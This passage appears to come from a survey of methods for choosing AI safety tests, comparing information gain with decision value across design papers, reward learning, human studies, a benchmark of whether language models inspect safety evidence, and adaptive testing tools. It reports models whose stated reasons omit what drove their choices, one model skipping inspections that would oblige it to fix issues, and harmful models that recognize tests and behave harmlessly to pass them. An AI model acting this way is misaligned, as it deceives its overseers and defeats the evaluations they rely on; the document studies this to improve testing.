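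A second set of experiments did include an information score. Classifiers were trained to sort vehicle outlines, satellite images or spoken vowels, starting with five labeled examples per class and adding 100 more selected by one of two scores. Mistakes about two priority classes in each dataset counted 50 times as much as other mistakes. One score measured information about future labels and treated all classes alike, while the other included the weights. Using the weighted score led to more examples from the priority classes and a lower weighted loss. Since the two scores differ only in the weights, the improvement came from including them.

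The paper also proves that weighting a loss has the same effect as changing the prior. An evaluator can multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by its stakes, rescale, and then calculate ordinary EIG. In the release example, a mistake about a harmful model has a loss of 100 and a mistake about a harmless one has a loss of 10, so the weighted probability of the harmful goal rises from 5 to 34 percent. The EIG of the tempting opportunity rises from 0.067 to 0.21 bits, but the quirk probe still has 0.63. If the evaluator also groups the two harmless hypotheses together, the tempting opportunity ranks first with 0.21 bits, but the quirk probe still scores 0.16 even though it has no value for the release decision. The weights give the harmful goal more influence on the score, but the score still rewards accurate description, like ordinary EIG.

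### Planning a response to each outcome

*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) presents GoBOED, a method for decisions that are too complicated for a formula and must meet a safety requirement at the lowest cost. The method first trains a network to approximate the posterior for any experiment and any outcome. For each simulated outcome, it draws samples from that posterior and passes them to an optimization program, which finds the lowest-cost plan that meets the requirement. The program also calculates how the cost would change if the samples shifted slightly. GoBOED uses this to calculate how the cost would change under a slightly different experiment, and improves the experiment step by step. The planning problem must be convex, which roughly means that the search cannot get stuck at a plan that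 is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

They compared this score with EIG on three tasks, each with one experiment to choose:

| Task | Experiment to choose | Decision | EIG's choice | Near-best choices for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a source | Sensor position on a 7 × 7 grid | Estimate the source's vertical coordinate | Near the center | A broad horizontal band |
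| Managing an epidemic | Day on which to count infections | Set the cheapest adequate quarantine rates | Day 5 | About days 7 to 11 |
| Dosing a drug | Hour at which to test the blood | Set the smallest adequate dose | Hour 17 | About hours 15 to 23 |

The two criteria disagree most clearly in the epidemic task, because day 5 falls outside the window. In the dosing task, the hour selected by EIG falls inside the window. Testing later generally allowed a slightly lower dose, and the search selected hour 22, but a doctor who tested at hour 17 would lose little. In all three tasks, the decision score was nearly flat over a wide range of experiments, while EIG tended to be clearly highest for one. A planner who can't run the most informative experiment may therefore have several alternatives that serve the decision about as well.

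Go and colleagues give a partial explanation. They prove that if the safety requirement depends on only some directions in the space of unknown parameters, learning about the other directions does not affect the search for a better experiment. The theorem covers requirements that depend on the parameters through a linear projection, such as one coordinate of a source's position. The epidemic and drug models are more complicated, so the evidence for them comes from the simulations.

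Two details of those simulations matter when applying them to rare disasters. First, the researchers simulated 500 datasets for each observation time but drew only 40 posterior samples for each dataset. The epidemic plan had to meet its requirement with 90 percent probability, so the result depended on roughly the worst four samples. Second, when no plan could meet the requirement, the researchers substituted the average cost from the cases in which one could. In a release decision, that would mean scoring a catastrophe as an ordinary outcome, so a test's ability to warn of one would add nothing to its estimated value.

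The calculation is also slow. Scoring one observation day for the epidemic took about 390 seconds, so scoring all 15 candidate days would take more than an hour and a half. The step-by-step search needed only three to five steps.

### Learning a decision rule along with the experiments

Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *ACTION-BED*, remove the inner search by looking for a rule instead of an action. The release example is small enough to show how this works. The tempting opportunity has two results and the company has two actions, so there are only four possible rules:

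| Rule | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always release | 4.5 |
| Withhold if the test flags the model, otherwise release | 6.4 |
| Release only if the test flags the model | −1.9 |
| Always withhold | 0 |

The best rule beats the best fixed action by 1.9, which is the VOI from the earlier calculation. A computer could get the same figure without calculating a posterior at all. It would simulate many models, run the test on each, apply a rule and average the results. In symbols, it looks for the rule *π* that minimizes

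$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,h}\,\ell(\pi(h),\theta)$$

where *h* is the record of experiments and results. The best rule takes the best action after every record, so its average loss equals the nested expression at the start of this section.

Larger problems have too many rules to list, so Rossa and colleagues train one network to act as the rule and another to choose the experiments. They adjust both networks to lower the same average loss. The method needs a simulator, and the simplest version of the method also needs a way to calculate from the simulator how a small change in an experiment would change the result.

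They compared it with DAD and ALINE, two methods that train a network to choose experiments by EIG. To make the comparison fair, they trained each method, froze its way of choosing experiments, and then trained a decision network on the data it collected. The table shows the mean squared error over 2,048 simulated runs, in units that differ from row to row.

| Task | Trained on the loss | DAD | ALINE | Random experiments |
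|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate two sources with 30 readings | 0.55 | 5.6 | 0.21 | 22.4 |
| Estimate a pendulum's physical properties | 6.0 | 7.2 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| Estimate a double pendulum's properties | 1.11 | 2.10 | 11.2 | 20.0 |

Training on the loss did better than DAD in every row, by a factor of ten in the first but by only a sixth in the second. ALINE had the best result on the first task, though it used about 2.5 times as much computing, and it did much worse on the pendulums. The researchers repeated the training five times for the first two tasks, and the advantage over DAD held, but they didn't repeat ALINE's training.

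Rossa and colleagues checked whether the decision networks, rather than the choice of experiments, caused the differences in the source task. They discarded the networks and estimated the positions from each method's data with standard statistical techniques, and the methods ranked in the same order.

It is harder to tell how much of the advantage comes from the criterion and how much from easier training. In the fourth task, the goal was to recognize a handwritten digit from five small patches of its image. The loss was logarithmic, so minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing information about the digit, by Bernardo's 1979 argument. A variant of DAD trained to maximize that information reached 95.1 percent accuracy on new images, while the network trained on the loss reached 97.4 percent. The two methods had the same objective in theory, so the 2.3-point difference must come from how well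 each was optimized.

Ordinary DAD couldn't calculate information about the digit, so it maximized information about the whole image. Its accuracy was 81.8 percent. Targeting the digit rather than the whole image appears to have mattered much more than replacing information with a loss, although the two versions of DAD also estimate information differently.

The source task gives another sign that the information-based methods, ALINE and DAD, did not fully maximize EIG. When the researchers trained their own method on a loss that keeps rewarding greater precision, it collected at least 17.1 nats of information by their estimate, compared with 14.8 for ALINE and 12.9 for DAD. No method could have collected more information than one that truly maximized EIG. The double pendulum task is better evidence for the criterion itself, because DAD collected about as much information there as the loss-trained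 method, or slightly more, and still had nearly twice the squared error.

In the source task, the method that collected the most information also made the largest errors. Its median squared error was about a thirtieth of that of the version trained on squared error, but its 99th-percentile error was 16 times as large. The version trained on squared error is therefore the better choice for decisions about rare, very harmful outcomes, despite its higher median error.

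Data collected for one decision rule can also lead to errors when used with another. When decision networks received data from a method other than the one they were trained with, their errors grew by a factor of 4 to about 1,100. The networks had learned to draw conclusions from which experiments the method chose as well as from the results, and those conclusions failed when a different method chose the experiments. A developer that gives its test results to a regulator should therefore also explain how it chose the tests.

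In the simulations, decision scores did not always take more computing time. For the single pendulum, training on the loss took 240 minutes, compared with 670 for DAD and 2,120 for ALINE. For a short list of behavioral tests with a few outcomes each, either score takes seconds to compute.

### Learning what someone wants

In all these tasks, the unknown is a physical quantity. The simulated case closest to learning a model's goals is reward learning, in which a computer asks a person questions to infer what they want. The result is a reward function, a rule that scores each thing a robot or program might do. The computer then searches for a policy, a way of behaving that earns a high score.

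Many reward functions lead to the same behavior. Doubling every option's score or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which option is best. Even reward functions that represent different preferences may rank the same available option highest. Information that only distinguishes between such functions can't improve the policy.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can cross the grass, follow the path or climb the stairs. There is a 90 percent chance that its owner values these first two routes at 10 and 4, and a 10 percent chance that the values are 2 and 6. The owner dislikes the stairs either mildly, at −5, or intensely, at −50. The odds of that are even, whatever the owner thinks of the grass. The robot may ask one question, and the owner will answer honestly:

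| Question | EIG (bits) | VOI |
|---|---|---|
| Would you rather have me climb the stairs or skip the delivery (worth −20)? | 1.00 | 0 |
| Would you rather have me cross the grass or follow the path? | 0.47 | 0.4 |

The first question has twice the EIG because its two possible answers are equally likely. But the robot wouldn't climb the stairs under any of the four reward functions, so the answer can't change its route. The answer to the second question usually confirms the robot's default choice of the grass, but one time in ten it moves the robot to the path and gains 4.

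Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) based a method on this distinction in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. The method keeps a set of policies that could still be best and finds the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then selects the question that would give the most information about that difference. In several simulated environments, it matched or beat methods that tried to learn the reward function accurately, with significantly fewer questions. The method still selects questions by the information they give, so it is a form of targeted information gain, not VOI. It would rate a question about two nearly equal policies as useful even if choosing the worse one would lose little reward.

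Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the user define when two reward functions count as equivalent, for instance when they rank all behaviors in the same order. Their method is designed to identify the right group of equivalent functions and ignore differences within it. It did better than standard information gain in a synthetic task, a simulated assistive-robot task and a language task with real data.

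The choice of groups depends on where the robot will have to act. If the grass and the path were both closed, the robot would have to choose between taking the stairs and skipping the delivery, and without asking, it would skip the delivery. The question about the stairs would then be worth 7.5, because half the time the answer would be that the owner barely minds them. An evaluator who groups two goal hypotheses together likewise assumes that they lead to the same consequences everywhere the model will be used, including situations no test has covered.

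Reward learning differs from testing a model because the simulated person wants the computer to learn the right reward function and answers truthfully, apart from some random error. A model with a covert harmful goal would have a reason to give misleading answers to the questions that matter most for its release.

### When the loss is wrong

Most of these studies score a decision-focused method on the loss it was designed to reduce, which gives it an advantage. They also specify that loss exactly, whereas a developer's estimate of the loss from a harmful release is much less certain. A fairer comparison would include cases in which the estimate is wrong.

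The single-pendulum experiment includes such a case. Rossa and colleagues trained one version of their method on ordinary squared error and another on a version that gives some of the pendulum's properties more weight. They scored both versions on both losses:

| How the method chose experiments | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| To reduce squared error | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| To reduce weighted squared error | 9.8 | 3.5 |
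| To maximize information (DAD) | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| At random | 29.0 | 12.6 |

DAD, which chooses experiments by EIG, came second on both losses. The version trained on the weighted error was 20 percent better than DAD when the weights were right and 36 percent worse when they were wrong. If each percentage point counted equally, that version would be the better choice only if the weights had at least about a 64 percent chance of being right. EIG is a hedge here for someone who doesn't know which loss applies, a conclusion also supported on other grounds in the previous section.

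The hedge isn't always necessary. On the double pendulum, the version trained on the weighted error had an ordinary squared error of 1.14, compared with 1.11 for the version trained on ordinary squared error and 2.10 for DAD. The best experiments for the two losses were similar in that task. An evaluator who calculates VOI for a short list of plausible losses may likewise find that the same tests rank highest under each one.

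### When conditions differ from the model

A decision can also fail because the actual case differs from the one planned for. In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) simulated a choice among three treatments whose benefits depend on one characteristic of the patient. The benefit of one treatment varies smoothly with that characteristic, while the benefits of the other two rise and fall abruptly. The computer began with 100 patient records, chose others from a pool of 299, and then picked treatments for 500 new patients.

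One criterion maximized information about which treatment was best for the patient. When the new patients were exactly as described, it led to the right treatment most often and left the least uncertainty. The researchers then tested 5,000 variations in which the patients' characteristic shifted by up to 0.3 standard deviations, and this criterion performed far worse. It had repeatedly selected records near points where a treatment looked best and too few from the surrounding area, where the benefit was smaller. The preferred treatment also changed more often under this criterion as new records came in.

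Their alternative maximizes information about which treatment has the best worst-case result within a set range of shifts. It did better than the other criteria on the shifted patients, both on average and in the worst cases, and nearly as well as the best criterion on the unshifted ones. For behavioral tests, the corresponding question would be whether a release decision would still be right if users' prompts and tools differed somewhat from those in the test.

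The advantage depended on choosing a sensible range. In a test on real records of patients with knee osteoarthritis, the researchers treated body mass index as the uncertain characteristic. When the records were accurate, there was no significant difference between the robust criterion and the original one. When the range was far too wide, the robust criterion did worse than several rivals on shifted patients, because the range included patients who don't exist.

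The robust version was also the slowest. In the one-dimensional task, it took 271 seconds to choose a record, compared with 163 seconds for information about the best treatment and 1.7 seconds for standard EIG. All three times are short next to a behavioral test that occupies an evaluator for a day.

Even in this study, the disturbance affects only the patients who need treatment, and the records the computer learns from remain accurate. None of the simulated subjects in this section changes its behavior because someone is measuring it, as a model with evaluation awareness might.

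The release example shows how that omission could lead to a worse decision. Suppose a developer's loss from releasing a harmful model is 240, so its action threshold is 4 percent. With a 5 percent prior, it would withhold the model by default. It runs the tempting opportunity test, believing that a harmful model would take the opportunity 40 percent of the time. If the model declines, the developer calculates a 3.1 percent probability of harm and releases it. By the developer's calculation, the test is worth 2.2. But if a harmful model recognizes the test and takes the opportunity only as often as a harmless one, 1 percent of the time, declining provides no evidence about its goal. The probability of harm is still 5 percent when the developer releases the model, and running the test leaves the developer 2.5 worse off than withholding without a test.

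## Experiments on how people and language models choose evidence

The computers in those simulations followed whichever criterion the researchers gave them. An evaluator who picks tests by judgment, or an AI agent that decides for itself what to check, may follow neither criterion. Psychologists have studied such choices by asking people to choose between two pieces of evidence that rank in opposite orders under the two criteria.

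In most of these experiments, the decision is a classification, such as naming the species of a specimen, and only accuracy counts. VOI then reduces to probability gain, the expected rise in the chance of a correct classification:

$$\mathrm{PG}=\sum_y P(y)\max_c P(c\mid y)-\max_c P(c)$$

Here *c* is a category and *y* is what the evidence shows. The first term is the chance of being right when guessing the most likely category after seeing the evidence, and the second is the same chance without the evidence. This is the VOI formula with a utility of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The VOI of a release decision is different because some mistakes in that decision are far worse than others.

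### Why early experiments were inconclusive

*Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) recalculated the results of several earlier experiments under different criteria. The criteria mostly ranked the available questions in the same order, so the experiments showed that people ask sensible questions but not which criterion they use.

In a 1988 medical experiment, Baron, Beattie and Hershey described a patient who had disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 64, 24 and 12 percent. The doctor could run only one test before treating the patient. One of the tests was always positive for B and C, and positive half the time for A. A negative result would prove A, and a positive result would still leave A the most likely disease, at 47 percent. The doctor would treat A either way, so the test's probability gain is zero, but people rated its usefulness at 48 out of 100. The researchers called this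 "information bias". Nelson points out that the test has an information gain of 0.26 bits, so the ratings look biased only if probability gain is the standard. Across all the tests, no single criterion explained the ratings best.

In a new experiment, Nelson then told 151 students about an invisible alien that was equally likely to be a "glom" or a "fizo", and asked them to rank four questions by how well each would help identify it. Information gain and probability gain rank two of the questions differently. About 30 percent of gloms and almost no fizos drink tea, while 70 percent of gloms and 30 percent of fizos gurgle. Asking about tea provides more information (0.17 bits against 0.12), but asking about gurgling raises the chance of a correct answer more (by 20 percentage points against 15). The students' rankings exactly matched the order by information gain in 32 percent of cases and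 the order by probability gain in 27 percent. The two orders differ only in which of these two questions comes second, so the result is weak evidence about which criterion people prefer.

### The plankton experiment

To get a clearer answer, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (*Experience matters*, 2010) had a computer search for cases in which two criteria disagree as strongly as possible. They turned these cases into a game of classifying pictures of plankton as species A or B. Each specimen had two variable features, such as eye color and claw color.

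In the first version, 70 percent of specimens belong to species A. One eye color occurs in 24 percent of species B and never in species A. One claw color occurs in 57 percent of species A and never in species B. Of 1,000 specimens, 700 are A and 300 are B, so a student who checks neither feature should always guess A and will be right 700 times. A student who checks the eye will also recognize 72 of the B specimens, for a total of 772 correct guesses. A student who checks the claw will be certain that 399 specimens are A. But the other 601 consist of 301 from A and 300 from B, so the best guess is still A and the student is still right 700 times.

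The claw has twice the information gain of the eye, 0.28 bits against 0.14, but its probability gain is zero. Like the quirk probe in the release example, it can shift beliefs substantially without changing the action.

The 129 students first learned these probabilities by guessing the species of specimens with both features visible and seeing a smiling or frowning face after each guess. They practiced until they almost always made the best guess, which typically took between about 700 and 1,100 specimens, depending on the version. The 113 who reached this level then classified 101 more specimens with both features hidden, and could uncover only one feature of each.

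The four versions also covered two other rules, impact (the average change in the probabilities) and the chance of learning the species for certain. The table shows how many people mostly chose the feature with the higher probability gain, and how many preferred it when the researchers gave them the same probabilities in words and numbers.

| Rules that favor the other feature | After practice | From words and numbers |
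|---|---|---|
| Information gain, impact and chance of certainty | 82% | 27% |
| The same three, with impact disagreeing more strongly | 82% | 30% |
| Impact only | 96% | 65% |
| Chance of certainty only | 97% | 58% |

After practice, large majorities followed probability gain even when every other rule favored the other feature. In the first version, the median student uncovered the eye, which had the higher probability gain, in 97 percent of trials. Information didn't seem to matter even as a tiebreaker. When Nelson and colleagues gave another group two features with equal probability gain, only 12 of 22 people chose the one with more information.

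When people read the probabilities in words and numbers, most of those in the first two versions chose the more informative feature instead. In the last two versions, their choices were indistinguishable from chance. Many of these people had just finished the plankton game with the same probabilities, but their choices in that game did not predict their choices in this task.

Later work found that the format matters more than this comparison suggests. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Meder, Crupi and Nelson, 2022) describes a 2017 study by Wu and colleagues that presented the probabilities in several formats, including pictures of frequencies. The share of people who followed probability gain ranged from about 20 to 90 percent. An evaluator reading a table of flag rates is therefore in the situation where people's choices are least predictable.

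### When some correct answers pay more

One simple explanation of the plankton results is that people choose evidence to improve their accuracy. Meder and Nelson (2012), in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, tested this by paying more for correctly identifying one species than the other. In one of their two settings, the rarer species makes up 44 percent of specimens. If every correct answer pays €2, the first feature adds about €0.16 to expected earnings per specimen and the second adds almost nothing. If correct answers for the more common species pay only €1, the first feature adds almost nothing and the second adds about €0.12.

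In their first experiment, 91 volunteers practiced with smiling and frowning faces, as before, and learned the real payoffs just before choosing features. In the second, 80 volunteers practiced with unequal points, so the best answer was sometimes the less likely species. Only 43 of the 80 mastered the practice task in the two hours allowed, compared with 80 of 91 in the first experiment.

| Payoffs during practice | Payoffs when choosing features | Mostly chose the feature that improves accuracy |
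|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 27 of 39 |
| Equal | Unequal | 28 of 38 |
| Unequal | Equal | 2 of 23 |
| Unequal | Unequal | 0 of 20 |

The payoffs that applied when people chose had little or no effect on which feature they picked. People who had practiced for accuracy chose the accuracy feature even when it earned them less. People who had practiced with unequal points chose the other feature even when it improved neither their accuracy nor their earnings. The first group's estimates of the probabilities were close to the true figures, so ignorance of the probabilities doesn't explain this pattern. The more informative feature differed between the two settings and people's choices did not switch with it, so information gain doesn't explain the pattern either.

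Meder and Nelson conclude that people look for whatever would have been most useful during practice. On this reading, the students in the 2010 study followed VOI for the decision they had practiced, and there is no sign that they could have recalculated it for a new one. Meder and Nelson also described the unequal payoffs to people in words and numbers, and found no consistent preference for either feature.

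In a release decision, one kind of error is much worse than the other. An evaluator whose experience comes from benchmarks that count every error equally may keep choosing tests that classify models accurately, even after learning that releasing a harmful model is ten times as bad as withholding a harmless one.

### Whether to look at all

Each of these experiments required people to look at one feature, and looking was free. People who can decline to look have to compare the value of the evidence with its cost. In *Costly information sampling* (2019), people could pay for more information before pointing at a target for a reward. They adjusted how much they bought in the right direction as the costs changed, but almost all of them bought more than the optimal amount.

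Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave language models a similar choice in a benchmark called SAFE. Each model plays a professional, such as the clinical director responsible for an emergency triage system, and must decide whether to inspect safety evidence or skip it and deploy the system at once. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns 0. The 900 scenarios cover five fields and vary four things:

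- the probability that inspection will reveal an issue (10, 40 or 70 percent);
- the severity of such issues, from a labeling mistake in the documentation to a bias against a protected group;
- the cost of inspecting (0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a warning that asking for the evidence may lead to a review that cancels the project);
- the form of the evidence, which is a report on offer, a report that may exist in the files, or scattered background records.

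For example, a scenario might have a 40 percent probability of a severe issue and an inspection cost of 30 points. The prompt doesn't state how often an issue leads to failure, so this example assumes that a system with a severe issue always fails and one without it always succeeds. Deploying without inspection then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150, or 0. A model that inspects can cancel if it finds the issue and deploy otherwise, which has an expected value of 60 before the inspection cost. Subtracting that cost leaves 30, so the model should inspect.

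| Probability of a severe issue | Deploy at once | Inspect first | Value of inspecting, before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| 40% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 70% | −75 | 30 | 105 |

The last figure is so high because a model that skips the inspection has to deploy. If it could cancel without inspecting, the inspection would be worth only 30 at a probability of 70 percent. For a trivial issue, inspection has no value at any probability, because the model would deploy whatever it found.

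Tafveez ran each scenario five times with each of four models. The table gives the share of runs in which the model inspected an available report.

| Model | All scenarios | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% probability | 70% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
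| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Severity had the largest effect on whether these models inspected. Finding out whether an issue exists provides the same number of bits whether the issue is trivial or severe, so the models weren't choosing by information gain. Most of them also inspected less often when inspection costs were higher. In both respects their behavior is closer to VOI. Opus is the exception on cost, because it inspected almost every time. It still inspected in 85 percent of runs when the prompt described the likely issues as having no functional impact. Like the people in the pointing task, it gathered evidence that the stated payoffs didn't justify.

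Tafveez emphasizes that probability had much less effect than severity. Raising it from 10 to 70 percent increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points, although it makes inspection seven times as valuable in the calculation above. But this average includes many scenarios in which probability should matter little. Suppose a model followed that calculation for the two higher levels of severity and treated the two lower ones as harmless. Across the four costs in points, the same rise in probability would increase its inspection rate by only 25 percentage points. The three models with room to change showed increases of 13 to 21 percentage points, which is not far below that.

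### Stated reasons and actual causes

Tafveez also asked each model to explain its choice in a few sentences. Another model sorted the explanations, and two people checked a sample of the labels. Between 92 and 100 percent of the explanations for inspecting weighed costs against benefits, and nearly all of those for skipping did too. None expressed a wish to avoid finding out. The percentages are high partly because the sorting rules put any explanation for inspecting that contained a comparison in the cost-benefit category, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare.

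To find out what drove the decisions, Tafveez reran cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, changing one detail each time. The models inspected in 91 to 100 percent of cases when inspection was made free, and in 79 to 100 percent when the issue was made more severe. Raising the probability to 70 percent changed 66 percent of Opus's decisions, but only 30 percent of Sonnet's, 19 percent of GPT-5.5's and 9 percent of o3's. Yet Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in more than 90 percent of its new explanations.

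The pattern was reversed for the form of the evidence. Tafveez replaced the scattered background records with a report that might exist in the files, without changing the probability or severity. This changed 48 to 80 percent of the decisions, but the models mentioned it in only 20 to 68 percent of their explanations.

The evidence about framing is more troubling than the evidence about skipped inspections. The models rarely skipped severe issues, so many of the skipped cases probably involved mild ones. A high probability of a mild issue is a poor reason to pay for an inspection, so a model could reasonably mention the probability and still skip. It is harder to justify changing a decision because the same evidence might come as a report instead of loose records, although a model might expect a report to be more reliable. Tafveez chose 25 cases per model in which framing seemed likely to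 matter, so the figures show that framing can change a decision but don't measure how often it does. Across the whole benchmark, 74 to 97 percent of matched scenarios had the same outcome under different framings.

A separate set of 50 scenarios tested whether models avoid evidence that would oblige them to act. When inspection was free and carried no obligation, all four models always inspected. The researcher then added a duty to fix any issue found, with a warning that this might delay or cancel the project. GPT-5.5 and Opus still always inspected, but o3's rate fell to 40 percent. When the researcher removed the warning but kept the duty, o3's rate was 86 percent. VOI can explain part of this drop in inspection, because a model that must fix every issue it finds can no longer deploy with a minor one.

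### Consequences for choosing tests

How people and models choose evidence affects how far a developer can rely on them to apply its chosen criterion, but it doesn't determine which criterion they should use. If the developer wants tests that improve its release decision, telling experienced evaluators about the stakes may not be enough, since the volunteers kept their old habits after being told about new payoffs. The developer can avoid this problem by calculating the scores from agreed estimates. Where that isn't practical, the plankton results suggest having evaluators practice on simulated releases with the real payoffs. However, nobody has tried this with behavioral tests, and about half of the volunteers failed to learn from unequal payoffs.

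A developer can test whether wording affects an AI agent's choices by describing the same candidate test as a formal audit in one run and as a review of old transcripts in another, then checking whether the agent still selects it. Reading the agent's explanation is a weaker check, because the agent might cite a probability that didn't affect its choice and omit the wording that did. SAFE covers only part of audit planning, because it offers one piece of evidence at a time and states the cost and payoffs. An agent planning an audit has to choose among many tests and estimate those figures itself.

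## Adaptive testing of language models

An AI agent's choice of evidence may change with the wording of the options. A program that chooses tests by formula avoids this problem, and researchers have tried several on real language models. Each program decides which prompts to run, or how many times to run them, as results come in. Most estimate how often a model does something, such as answer correctly or refuse a harmful request. Some choose runs by a criterion similar to expected information gain (EIG), and others use one closer to value of information (VOI).

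### Stopping when the estimate is precise

A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, so evaluators often run each prompt several times, usually with the number fixed in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops the runs early if the results are already clear.

The tool estimates a model's average score on a task. As results arrive, it calculates a 97 percent credible interval, the range that contains the true average with 97 percent probability if the statistical assumptions hold. It ends the task when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, 5 percentage points by default. It applies a similar rule to each prompt, so most repeat runs go to prompts on which the model is inconsistent. The tool can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking.

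Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass or fail, a rating from 0 to 10, and a continuous score) with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 prompts with 10 runs per prompt, or about 2,000 trials. The tool let every trial finish and recorded when it would have stopped, so the early and full scores came from the same responses. Stopping early would have cut the number of trials by 57 to 97 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would have changed the score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The reduction in trials was largest for continuous scores, because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail.

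This rule is much closer to EIG than to VOI because it rewards a more precise estimate, whatever the developer plans to do with the score.

### How a release limit changes the number of runs

Suppose a company will release a model only if evaluators are 95 percent sure that its rate of some harmful behavior is below a set limit. The evaluators start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If the model behaves well in all of its first *n* runs, the probability that its failure rate is above *u* is

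$$P(\text{rate}>u)=(1-u)^{n+1}$$

Setting this to 5 percent gives the number of clean runs the company needs. The last column shows how likely a model that fails once in 200 runs on average is to produce that many clean runs in a row.

| Release limit | Clean runs needed | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 94% |
| 5% | 58 | 75% |
| 1% | 298 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | below 0.001% |

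With no failures, the interval runs from zero up to the bound, so a rule that stops at a width of 5 percentage points would stop after 58 runs. That is 45 more runs than a company with a 20 percent limit would need, and over 2,900 fewer than a company with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would need. A model that fails once in 200 runs has a failure rate five times the second company's limit, yet it would have a 75 percent chance of passing all 58 runs.

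Testing under a width rule can also continue long after the decision is clear. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the model fails twice in its first 40 runs. The probability that its failure rate is below the limit is already less than 1 percent, so the company could stop testing and withhold the model. But if the model's true rate is 5 percent, the 97 percent interval would take roughly 360 runs to narrow to 5 percentage points.

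The uniform prior has little effect on the table because it is equivalent to one extra clean run. The choice of prompts matters far more, since three thousand clean runs of one prompt put an upper bound on the failure rate only for that prompt.

### The safeguard for rare events

Pilditch recognized that an early stop could miss rare events. When the estimated score is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the stopping width. The interval then has to be narrower than 1 percentage point, instead of 5, before testing stops. In the table's calculation, that would raise the number of clean runs needed to stop from 58 to 298.

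The safeguard is partly a decision weight, because it depends on which outcome the evaluators count as a success. It applies only to success rates near zero, whereas a rule based only on precision would treat rates of 1 and 99 percent alike, since their intervals are equally wide. Pilditch explains that a rare success shows that a model has a capability, while rare failures at a task it can clearly do are "less decision-relevant."

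That reasoning suits a test of whether a model can ever complete a dangerous task. In a test of whether a model behaves safely, rare failures may matter most, and the safeguard's effect depends on which outcome evaluators score as 1. A mostly safe model scores near zero and gets the extra runs if that outcome is a harmful act, but scores near 100 percent and gets none if it is a refusal. Evaluators who use the tool for safety tests should therefore score the harmful act as 1.

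Pilditch chose the factor of five using simulated data with a true rate of about 0.65 percent, not from an estimate of harm. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7 percent. With a factor of five, it ran 910 trials and estimated 0.8 percent. Larger factors used most of the 2,000-trial budget and improved the estimate only slightly. The safeguard therefore also corrects a statistical problem, because an interval 5 points wide is too coarse for a rate below 1 percent. Optstop is a precision rule with a crude decision weight, which by default is the same for harmless quirks and catastrophic behaviors.

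The safeguard's default trigger is 1 percent, and none of the nine main settings activated it because the lowest score was about 5 percent. In the separate simulation, Pilditch raised the trigger to 10 percent. If the trigger depends on the same running estimate, the 2.7 percent reached after 120 trials would have been too high to activate the safeguard at the default.

The tool would be unsuitable for a limit of 1 in 1,000 even with a narrower stopping width. For pass-or-fail scores, its statistical model keeps each prompt's rate between 0.25 and 99.75 percent to avoid numerical errors, so its estimate of the average rate can't fall below 1 in 400, however many clean runs the evaluators add.

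### Spending runs near a threshold

A testing tool can take a threshold into account when it chooses prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026; extended from a 2025 workshop paper) estimates how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above a threshold. For example, it might estimate how many harmful requests a model refuses more than 95 percent of the time.

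Let γ be the current probability that a prompt's pass rate is below the threshold. If the prompts' rates are independent, the variance of the count is

$$\mathrm{Var}(W)=\sum_m \gamma_m(1-\gamma_m)$$

The method runs the prompt that it expects to reduce this sum most, updates γ for that prompt, and repeats.

Suppose evaluators start with uniform priors on the refusal rates of two prompts and run each prompt 20 times. The model refuses the first prompt every time and the second 10 times. The probability that the refusal rate is above a 95 percent threshold is then 66 percent for the first prompt and almost zero for the second. Kher and colleagues' method would run the first prompt again, because it is still unclear whether its refusal rate is above the threshold, whereas a rule based on interval width would run the second, because its refusal rate is less precisely known.

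γ(1 − γ) is the squared-error member of DeGroot's family of uncertainty measures. The method is therefore a one-step VOI rule for someone who reports the probability that each prompt is above the threshold and whose reports are scored by squared error. It falls between choosing tests by information gain and choosing them by decision value. The threshold directs runs toward a question that could matter for release, but the scoring gives a mistake about a request for a nerve agent the same weight as a mistake about a request for an insult.

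Kher and colleagues compared the method with cycling through the prompts in order. It needed 43 to 44 percent fewer runs on two benchmarks for AI agents, one of simulated household tasks and one of web research. On MT-Bench, where they used it to compare two models' answers, it needed fewer than half as many.

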